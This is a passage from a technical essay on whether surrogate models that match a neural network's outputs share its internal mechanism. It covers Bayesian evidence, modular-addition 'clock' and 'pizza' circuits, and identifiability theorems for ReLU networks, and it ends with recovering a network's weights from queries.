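Suppose someone trains a surrogate to match a network's outputs and initially gives even odds that the two share a mechanism. Suppose also, for illustration, that the surrogate would agree with the network with probability 0.99 if they share a mechanism and 0.95 if they do not. The second probability is high because training adjusts the surrogate until its outputs match, and a flexible model can usually achieve this whatever the network does inside. Agreement then raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

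Testing the surrogate on held-out inputs adds little evidence that it shares the model's mechanism. If those inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, a surrogate with a different mechanism will probably match the model on them too. Ten such agreements would raise the probability of a shared mechanism to only 60% even if they were independent, and they are not, because a surrogate that matches on one batch will probably match on the next.

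A disagreement would have been more informative. With the same numbers, the surrogate disagrees with probability 0.01 if the mechanism is shared and 0.05 if it is not, so a disagreement lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 17%. Researchers who retrain a surrogate after each disagreement and report only the final match discard the better evidence.

Now suppose a researcher writes down an algorithm without tuning it to the network's outputs, then tests it on unusual inputs. If the network uses the same mechanism, their outputs agree with probability 0.99, as before, but an algorithm that works differently would agree with probability only 0.05 on these inputs. Agreement raises a 50% prior probability of a shared mechanism to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.05), or about 95%. The outputs match in both cases, but agreement is weak evidence of a shared mechanism when the surrogate was fitted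 to produce it.

Anderson considered a related objection to his proof, that a result should favour a theory that predicted it over one adjusted afterwards to fit it. He accepted that a successful prediction supports the combination of representation and processes that produced it, but denied that it supports the representation alone, since the same representation with other processes would have predicted something else. He also thought it normal to modify a good theory when it fails, because every current theory is wrong somewhere. He was right that modifying a theory is not a fault, but a result provides little support for a theory that was modified to fit it.

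Agreement on unusual inputs is better evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on ordinary ones. Two clocks that both show the right time could contain almost anything, but if both lose several seconds a day in hot weather, they may well both have steel pendulums, which lengthen in the heat and swing more slowly. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, say that one advantage of neural networks over psychological theories is that the networks generate testable predictions for arbitrary inputs. People who test surrogates can also get predictions for arbitrary inputs, so they can choose inputs on which rival accounts disagree. For example, the counting network and the comparing network give different outputs when both inputs are 0.5, so that one test is more informative than any number of further tests with zeros and ones.

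The 95% figure depends on several conditions, including that the researcher did not choose the algorithm because it passed. If someone tries 50 wrong algorithms, each with an independent 5% chance of agreeing with the network, the chance that at least one agrees is 92%. The figure also depends on how likely the algorithm was to be right before the test. If that probability was only 1%, passing the same test raises it to 17%.

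The 5% also has to cover every other way the network might work, including ways nobody has thought of. Some of these may be functionally equivalent to the algorithm but use different steps, so they would pass every output test that it passes. Suppose the proposed mechanism starts with a probability of 50%, functionally equivalent rivals together have 10%, and all other rivals have 40%. If output tests eliminate all the other rivals, the probability of the proposed mechanism rises to 50/60, or 83%. More output tests cannot raise it further.

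Anderson thought only decisive physiological data would settle whether mental images are pictures or propositions, and he did not expect neuroscientists to find any soon. Researchers who have a neural network's weights are better placed, because they can read and change every activation.

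## Networks that give the same answers by different means

Researchers can test whether matching outputs imply a shared mechanism by comparing pairs of trained networks, because they can look inside both. Much of this work uses modular addition, which has few enough inputs that researchers can measure agreement on all of them instead of estimating it from a sample. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 3,481 input pairs.

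### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. Each network first converted each number into a learned list of numbers called an embedding. In many of the networks, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock. The researchers found two procedures that these networks used to add, the clock and the pizza.

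The sum 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, which gives 1, shows how the procedures differ. Measured clockwise from 12, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock procedure adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. A network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so to add two angles it needs identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

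and therefore has to multiply a number that comes from one input by a number that comes from the other. Attention blocks can do this.

The pizza procedure averages the two positions instead, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 10 and 3, this point is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The procedure then doubles the angle to get 30°, the position of 1. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 and 8 also add up to 1, but their midpoint is at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 30° again. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. ReLU units can do the doubling without multiplying the inputs together, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

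The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

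### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues worked out the logit that each procedure should give to a candidate answer c for the sum a + b. If w is the angle between the positions of 0 and 1 on a circle, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor that the two formulas share equals 1 when c is the right answer. A clock therefore gives the right answer the same logit for every sum, but a pizza gives it a lower logit when the inputs are far apart. On the 12-hour clock, a pizza's logit is 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.71 for 5 + 8.

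"The Clock and the Pizza" compares an ordinary transformer with one whose attention is fixed to give both inputs equal weight. One test measured how much the logits for right answers vary among sums whose inputs are equally far apart, as a fraction of how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one scored 0.85.

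Another test measured how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. A pizza uses only the average of the embeddings, so a change to either one should have the same effect. In a clock, the effects usually differ. The similarity between the effects was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula for about 75%.

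Both networks choose the right answer for every sum, so comparing only their labels would show perfect input-output fidelity. Comparing their logits would reveal a difference, with no need to look inside either network. The clock and the pizza therefore show that networks with matching labels can use different mechanisms, but they don't show this for networks with matching logits.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As the strength increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze how those networks add, leaving that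 for later work.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this argument on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on.

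The networks do something similar with their circles. One circle in the constant-attention network places 0 and 1 seventeen positions apart, so its numbers run 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. Another places them three positions apart and runs 0, 20, 40, 1 and so on. Suppose, to simplify, that the units for each circle can only narrow the answer to five neighbouring numbers on that circle. If the answer is 0, the first circle's units leave 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14, and the second's leave 19, 39, 0, 20 and 40. Only 0 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, and their abstract algorithm picks out several that contain the answer and combines them.

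Although this description is general, it makes predictions that could have failed. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of different circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which the sums wrap around), and this matched the networks they trained on many moduli. They also predicted that first-layer units would respond to the inputs in simple waves. In networks made only of MLP layers, they could replace every unit with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy on the test sums. Transformers needed an additional kind of wave after the first layer.

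They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The clock and the pizza are the same at the level of the abstract algorithm, but they differ at the level of a single circle, where a clock computes the position of the sum and a pizza computes a midpoint. Both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different things. For example, predicting which sums a network is least confident about requires knowing that pizzas have trouble with numbers opposite each other on the circle, which the abstract algorithm leaves out.

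A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), challenges the distinction even for single circles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the values that reach the first layer's ReLU functions in a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, looking separately at the units for each circle. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these values lay in the flat disc of midpoints that a pizza network should produce. They found similar patterns across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the pure clock does not arise in practice.

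This is good evidence against describing ordinary transformers as pure clocks, but it doesn't show that they work exactly like pizzas. A small part of the variation in a layer can have a large effect on the output. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the embedding test from Zhong and colleagues, the two kinds of transformer still differed strongly on average, although the test could not classify every network correctly. They also report that some units in the ordinary transformers carry an additional signal that depends on the sum.

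Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also give a clearer example of different internals, a network trained to receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first layer keeps a separate position for each input, which they describe as a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Swapping the inputs changes the point on the torus but not the midpoint on the disc, so the order of the inputs can be calculated only from the torus. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and count both as one family, but the networks differ by the stricter standard of having the same intermediate variables.

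### Two drawings of a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour on those inputs. Researchers can draw each unit's activations in the same way to see how the network builds up the picture.

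One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them, adding units and connections over many generations. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They trained the other network conventionally, adjusting its weights until it reproduced the first network's image of a skull.

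The trained and evolved networks produce matching pictures, but their units build them up very differently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, because information about one concept is split among disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They illustrate entanglement with an image generator in which the units that change someone's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. The evolved network had much less of either problem.

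They then varied the networks' weights one at a time and redrew the picture. Changing single weights varied the concepts behind the picture far better in the evolved network than in the trained one. The two networks produce the same pixels but respond differently to modification, so matching outputs would be a poor guide for anyone planning to edit a network or train it further.

The comparison shows that networks with matching outputs can have very different internals, but not how different they usually are. The networks had very different histories, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing single images is a toy problem. They present their concern about large models as a hypothesis.

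### A correct formula that a network may not follow

The same problem arises when the surrogate is a formula that a person has written. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit's position is D, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16, N / B^D is about 15.9, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is 15. Three networks trained from different random starting values gave the right answer on 99.83% of new combinations of N and B.

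Darade and Thorat then looked for the formula's steps inside the networks by fitting linear readouts, called probes, to the activations at each position in the prompt. At the position that holds D, the probes recovered B^D almost perfectly (an R² of 1.00) and N / B^D nearly as well (0.96). For some of the quantities, however, probes worked almost as well on untrained networks, which weakens this evidence for the formula.

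Darade and Thorat also tested whether the networks use these quantities. They took the information that the answer-producing parts of a network read from the position holding D and replaced it with the information those parts would have read from another prompt. Using a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, though it should have if the position were supplying N / B^D. Using a prompt that differed only in D changed the answer to that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The position was therefore passing on which digit to find, not a partly completed calculation.

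This rules out one way the networks could follow the formula. A wider search found that information about N, B and D mostly travels separately to the positions that produce the answer. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out how the networks combine it there, so the networks could still be carrying out some version of the formula at those positions.

### Networks trained alike

These cases mostly compare networks that differ in their design or how they were made. Networks with the same design, data and training method are often much more alike. When Darade and Thorat searched each of their three networks for the connections that matter most, 17 of the 18 they found were common to all three. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

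Whether a network uses circles, and how many, depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention and width of their transformers and found circles in only about a third of the successful one-layer networks. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without learned embeddings use about half as many different circles as there are numbers, while networks with learned embeddings or an extra layer use far fewer.

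McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how similar networks are when only their random starting values differ. The task was to read strings containing three kinds of bracket and report, at each position, which bracket was there, how deeply the brackets were nested, and whether the string was still valid. McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and gave them the same input and output weights. McCann analysed the networks with five methods:

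- reading the weights directly;
- training sparse autoencoders and transcoders;
- intervening on components;
- mapping the regions in which the ReLU layers act linearly;
- labelling the weights of one copy to make a specification of its algorithm.

McCann compared the outputs of the first copy with those of the other four using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Three of the four pairs fell below the limit of 0.0001 McCann had set in advance. McCann then replaced the output of each of ten components with its average value. The effects on the first copy correlated only loosely with the effects on the others, at between 0.52 and 0.69 against a target of 0.99.

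McCann argues that the copies hold much the same information in different coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy did worse at reconstructing another copy's activations than guessing their average. After a single rotation of those activations, it did almost as well as an autoencoder trained on them. McCann found a similar pattern in nine independently trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, where an autoencoder from one version accounted for 85–99% of the variation in the others after rotation. McCann applied the full set of five methods only to the bracket networks.

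Rotating the coordinates is a harmless difference, like listing a layer's units in another order. But these scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem, because random noise with the same average and covariance as the activations scored 94–98% on the bracket network. McCann also compared when individual features were active in the Pythia models, and the average correlations were only 0.25–0.44 even after rotation. A rotation can't explain the results for the ten components either, because disabling a component has the same effect on the output whatever coordinates the network uses. Either the copies divide the work differently among their components, or McCann's method paired the wrong components.

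Evidence that similar networks converge makes it more likely, before any test, that a surrogate shares the original network's mechanism, but only if the surrogate was made in much the same way. A copy with the same design and training data might meet this condition, but a decision tree or a transcoder does not.

### How close the outputs have to be

Even a surrogate of the same kind as the original may not match its outputs. In knowledge distillation, researchers train a student network to reproduce the probabilities a teacher network gives to each answer. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that the outputs of student and teacher often still differed greatly, even when the student had the capacity to match its teacher perfectly. They attributed this largely to training, which failed to find weights that would have produced a match.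 They also found that students that matched their teachers more closely did not always do better on new examples.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models whose outputs nearly match. The models in the family they considered, which includes many language models, turn the input into a list of numbers (its representation) and score each possible answer by comparing this list with another that stands for the answer. They proved that the KL divergence between two such models' outputs can be very small even when their representations are dissimilar. They observed the same in networks trained to classify small photographs.

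The KL divergence allows this because it gives little weight to unlikely answers. If one model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence, but the natural logarithms of the probabilities differ by almost 14. In these models, the log probabilities are directly related to the representations, so a large difference in log probability can reflect a large difference in the representations.

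Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance, based on how much the differences between the models' log-probabilities vary. They proved that two models that are close by this measure must have similar representations, apart from harmless changes of coordinates. To use this result, a tester needs accurate probabilities for unlikely answers as well as likely ones, which many commercial models do not provide. The guarantee also applies only to the representation from which the model calculates its answer, so two models could reach similar representations by different steps.

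## When a network's function fixes its parameters

Under some conditions, two networks that compute exactly the same function must also have the same weights and biases, apart from changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering or rescaling units. They then compute the same intermediate values, up to order and scale, so anything a reader correctly learns about one is true of the other. Mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind since the 1990s, mostly about plain layered networks. Whether these theorems are useful for studying a surrogate depends on their conditions.

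### Changes that leave the function alone

A layer of two ReLU units with one output computes

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + d

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' lists of input weights, w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by those weights, b₁ and b₂ are the units' biases, v₁ and v₂ are their output weights, and d is the output's own bias.

Reordering and rescaling left the counting network's outputs unchanged, and the same is true of any layer of this form. Reordering swaps w₁, b₁ and v₁ with w₂, b₂ and v₂. In a deeper network, reordering a hidden layer also requires reordering the next layer's weights to match.

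Rescaling multiplies a unit's input weights and bias by some c > 0 and divides its output weight by c. The two changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. A negative c would not work because it would make the unit active on the wrong inputs.

The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Tanh units cannot be rescaled. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculate that a single layer of 128 tanh units has at least 1.31 × 10^254 equivalent parameter settings from reordering and sign reversal alone.

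A ReLU network is identifiable if every other network with the same architecture and function differs from it only in the order and scaling of its hidden units.

### Reading weights from bends

The counting network shows how a function can determine the weights. Its output depends only on s = x₁ + x₂. It is 0 while s is negative, rises with slope 1 until s = 1, and then falls with slope −1. The two units switch on at the bends, s = 0 and s = 1. The slope changes by +1 at the first bend and by −2 at the second, and these changes are the units' output weights.

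A unit that is active below a bend instead of above it could produce the same change in slope, but the output would then no longer be flat when s is very negative. Its slope there would be −1 if only the first unit were flipped, 2 if only the second were, and 1 if both were. So no other two-unit ReLU network computes this function on all real inputs, except reordered or rescaled versions of this one.

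The argument needs inputs on both sides of each bend. If the only inputs are the four combinations of 0 and 1, the outputs don't reveal the bends, and the comparing network matches just as well.

### How uniqueness fails

A network's function does not fix the parameters of a dead unit, one that never switches on. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer is dead if its input weights and bias are all negative, because the ReLU activations it receives are never negative. Its output weight could be anything without changing the function.

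Two units are duplicates if they have the same input weights and bias, or if one unit's weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. If two units both compute ReLU(x), the function depends only on the sum of their output weights, so output weights of 3 and 0 give the same function as 1 and 2, or 10 and −7.

Units can also cancel into a linear function. For every z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, because at least one of the two terms is always zero. A network can therefore pass on a number x unchanged by computing

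ReLU(x − k) − ReLU(k − x) + k

for any k. The bends of the two units cancel, so the outputs give no clue to k.

Larger groups can do something similar, as Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres show in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2023). One of their examples is

ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The three units' input weights add up to zero, and reversing all their signs does not change the function. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the reversal changes the activations from 2, 0 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1, but the output is still 2.

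With more than one hidden layer, a later unit can hide what an earlier one does. For any a > 0,

ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) = ReLU(x − 1)

The inner unit switches on at x = −a, but the outer unit stays off until x = 1, so the output doesn't bend at −a, and we can't determine a from the function.

Dead units and hidden bends matter little to someone who wants to know how a network works, since they barely affect what it does. Another example from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues is harder to dismiss. These two networks each have two hidden layers of one unit:

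−ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1

Two networks with the same architecture can compute the same function on every real number but take their steps in a different order. For example, suppose two networks both limit x to the range from 0 to 1 and then subtract 1. The first raises values below 0 to 0 and then lowers values above 1 to 1, and the second does this in the opposite order. When x = −2, the activations are 0 and 1 in the first network and 3 and 0 in the second, and both output −1.

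### The theorems and their conditions

In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, Sussmann (1992) studied tanh networks with one hidden layer. A network is minimal if no smaller network of this kind computes the same function, so it has no useless or duplicate units. Two minimal networks that compute the same function have the same weights, except that their hidden units may be reordered or have their signs reversed.

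Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output*, proved a similar result for tanh networks of any depth, under a few generic conditions that exclude only special coincidences among the weights. If two such networks compute the same function, they must have the same number of layers and units, and the same parameters up to reordering and sign reversal.

Deep ReLU networks are harder because they can have hidden symmetries, which are parameter changes other than reordering and rescaling that leave the function unchanged. Each unit has a boundary, the set of inputs where it switches on or off. A first-layer unit's boundary is a hyperplane, which is a straight line when the network has two inputs. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier units, and these crossings reveal how the units are connected. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*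 (2020), Rolnick and Kording proved that a network has no hidden symmetries if every unit's boundary crosses the boundaries of all units in the adjacent layers, and if switching a unit near those crossings always changes the output's slope. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider the crossing requirement strong.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output includes some networks that are unique among general networks of the same shape. The outputs on any open set of inputs are enough to establish this uniqueness. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, as does the set of all pairs of numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a counterpart for architectures whose hidden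 layers are all at least as wide as the input. In both cases these networks take up a positive share of the possible parameter settings. But the theorems only establish that such networks exist, so anyone with a particular trained network still has to check whether it is one of them.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions for a particular network and a particular set of inputs:

- no unit's input weights are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer, so no hidden layer can be wider than the layer before it;
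- every unit switches on or off somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach it;
- each switch affects the network's output;
- the bends that later layers produce never line up into a complete hyperplane, which could pass for the boundary of an earlier unit.

The two networks that limit x to the range from 0 to 1 don't meet the last condition because they have only one input. With one input, a hyperplane is a point, so bends from different layers look the same.

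If two networks with the same architecture both meet these conditions and agree on the whole set of inputs, then their parameters are the same up to reordering and rescaling, so they also agree on every input outside the set. This conclusion is much stronger than the one the rule of three gives, which bounds the rate of disagreement only for the distribution the tests came from.

A corollary applies this to training. When one network generates the data and another learns from them, the learner's expected error can be zero only if the learner has recovered the first network's parameters up to reordering and rescaling. Both networks have to meet the conditions, so the corollary doesn't rule out a learner that violates them and reaches zero error with different weights. Someone who cannot look inside a network also has no direct way to check that it meets the conditions.

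### How common identifiable networks are

For one shape of ReLU network, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete answer. The network has two hidden layers, and the first is no wider than the input. For almost all parameter settings, the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases are enough to tell whether the network is identifiable. It fails to be identifiable in only three situations:

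- a unit in that layer has only negative input weights and a negative bias, so it is dead;
- a unit there has only positive ones, so it is always active and acts linearly;
- every unit there has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and its other weights and its bias are negative, which hides that first-layer unit's bend.

Their formulas imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of parameter settings are identifiable when each hidden layer has 10 units, and between 84% and 92% when each has five. They also give an algorithm that quickly decides whether two networks of this shape compute the same function, although the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

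Identifiability is harder to predict in deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers can be unidentifiable even if its first two layers are identifiable together and its last two are too. Checking layers two at a time is therefore not enough to show that the whole network is identifiable.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks have hidden symmetries. They drew 5,000 networks of each shape, with the input and hidden layers all the same width. They used a measure from *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) that counts the independent ways small changes to the parameters can alter the function. A network that reaches the maximum for its architecture probably has no hidden symmetries.

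| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Each percentage is the share of networks that reached the maximum. The percentages may be slightly too low, because the method can underestimate the measure but cannot overestimate it. The networks had random weights, and training may add or remove hidden symmetries.

Many hidden symmetries are minor. For example, if two units in adjacent layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect on the output. Two networks that differ only in this weight compute the same function, but they can respond differently if someone forces the earlier unit on while the later one is active.

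### The same function with different internal geometry

Large networks often have more units than their function needs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied what the spare units in a network with one hidden layer can do to its representational geometry, the pattern of similarities between its activations on different inputs. Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both.

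The counting network's hidden activations are 1 and 0 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hidden layer represents the two inputs identically. Suppose we add a third hidden unit that computes max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂) and give it an output weight of zero. The activations are now 1, 0 and 10 on (1, 0) but 1, 0 and 0 on (0, 1). The hidden layer therefore represents the two inputs very differently, but the network still computes the same function.

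Removing the third unit would show that it does nothing, but spare units can be harder to spot. Two copies of that unit with output weights of 5 and −5 would also leave the function unchanged, yet removing only one would change the output on (1, 0) by 50.

Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks computing a fixed function, the range of similarity scores a network can have with a reference geometry widens as units are added, until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are few compared with the number of values in each, as with ten photographs, a large enough network can usually have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference geometry, whatever function it computes. For ten test inputs, 44 units more than the minimum are enough. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence about a network's function, and two networks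 with the same function may score very differently.

These are the possible extremes, and a trained network may be far from them. Theiss and colleagues also show that the geometry can become unique again if we consider only the parameter settings with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. This excludes spare units that contribute nothing, since they add to the sum, and under certain conditions the geometry is the same for networks of any width. Many training methods penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards this minimum, but a trained network may stop well short of it.

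### Surrogates with a different architecture

The theorems apply to pairs of networks of the same kind. Even Fefferman's, which does not assume that the architectures match, requires both to be tanh networks. None of the theorems covers a surrogate that is a decision tree or a handwritten algorithm.

A surrogate of the same kind can escape them just by being slightly larger. With s = x₁ + x₂ as before, a network with three ReLU units could compute

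2 − ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(−s) − 2ReLU(1 − s)

The larger network's output equals the counting network's for every pair of real numbers. On inputs of 0 and 1, the counting network has a unit that is active only when both inputs are 1. The larger network has no such unit, but it has one that is active only when both are 0, and it reaches its answer by subtracting from 2. The counting network is unique among networks with two units, but a third unit allows a different calculation.

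Some information carries over between networks of different widths. Theiss and colleagues list symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and prove that if two such networks differ only by these symmetries, every bend in the function they compute corresponds to at least one unit in each network. Both the counting network and the larger one have units that switch at s = 0 and s = 1. Someone who studied only the larger network could work out where the counting network's units switch, but not on which side of those points they are active.

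Transcoders resemble this case, since each has one hidden layer and replaces an MLP block that also has one. If both used ReLU and matched exactly on an open set of inputs, the transcoder would need a unit for every bend that the block produces there. But in practice transcoders only approximate the block, so even this guarantee does not apply.

### When "equal" becomes "close"

Networks with nearly the same outputs can work very differently. By Fefferman's theorem, two generic tanh networks with different numbers of layers cannot have exactly the same function. But a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, including a deep network's, as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. A match between a surrogate and the original therefore shows how many layers the original has only if the match is exact.

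Closeness also fails to fix the parameters of networks with the same architecture. This network has one input and three units:

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2ReLU(x − 0.500001) + ReLU(x − 0.500002)]

The network's output is a spike 0.001 high and zero everywhere else, so it never differs by more than 0.001 from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. But the product of each unit's input and output weights has a size of at least 1,000. Rescaling can't change this product, so at least one of the two weights always has a size above 31. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general proof by Petersen and others that covers any depth, any activation function in practical use, and any architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer. The outputs of such networks can approach zero everywhere while their parameters grow without limit under any rescaling.

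Near-duplicates are another problem. Suppose a network computes

3ReLU(x) + 0 × ReLU(x − 0.001)

and another has output weights of 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 0. The units are not exact duplicates, so the two functions differ, and someone with perfect measurements could tell them apart. But their outputs never differ by more than 0.002. Anyone who accepts errors of that size faces the same ambiguity as with exact duplicates.

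Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020), in *GENNI*, searched for this kind of ambiguity. They used gradient descent to find parameters that gave nearly the same outputs as a given network, then plotted slices of the parameter space around them. One network they studied was LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 60,000 parameters. The settings that met their threshold for similar outputs formed a connected region, and many of them could be changed slightly in any direction within the slice and still meet the threshold.

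Stricter measures of closeness give better guarantees. Spikes like the one above are low but steep, so a measure that compares slopes as well as outputs would detect them. Using such a measure, Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs (2019) showed in *How Degenerate Is the Parametrization of Neural Networks with the ReLU Activation Function?* that, under certain conditions, closeness implies similar parameters for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote that comparable results for deep ReLU networks had yet to be established. Closeness under the stricter distance that Nielsen and colleagues defined for log-probabilities guarantees only that the final representations are similar.

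The theorems also assume that two networks agree on a whole region, but testers can check only a finite number of inputs. Some researchers have found conditions under which a finite set of inputs distinguishes a network from others with nearly the same parameters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no result that did this for all deep ReLU networks of the same architecture. For language models, there are only finitely many prompts of any given length, so prompts alone never fill an open set.

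A copy recovered from queries is the kind of surrogate that comes closest to meeting the theorems' conditions. It can have the same architecture as the original, and its maker can choose inputs on either side of a bend and measure the change in slope.

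## Recovering parameters from queries

Uniqueness theorems show that a network's outputs can determine its weights, but copying the network still requires calculating them. This is possible for ReLU networks because their output bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. A network with one hidden unit is simple enough to solve by hand.

### One unit by hand

Suppose we can send any inputs to this network and see its exact outputs, but cannot see the numbers inside it:

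f(x₁, x₂) = 2ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

When we hold x₂ at 0 and raise x₁, the output stays at 0 until x₁ = 5/3 and then rises with slope 6. When we hold x₁ at 0 and raise x₂, the output stays at 0 until x₂ = 5/4 and then rises with slope 8.

Each jump in slope is the unit's output weight multiplied by one of its input weights. Both jumps share the same output weight, so the input weights are in the ratio 6:8, or 3:4. The positions of the bends give the bias, because a unit's total input is zero where it switches. With weights of 3 and 4, the bends at 5/3 and 5/4 both require a bias of −5, which confirms that they belong to the same unit.

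The outputs determine only the products 2 × 3 and 2 × 4, not the separate weights. This ambiguity is harmless because rescaling a unit is a symmetry.

The unit's sign is a more serious problem. A unit with weights −3 and −4 and a bias of 5 switches at the same places but is active on the other side of them. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) for every z,

2ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) = 2ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5) + 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10

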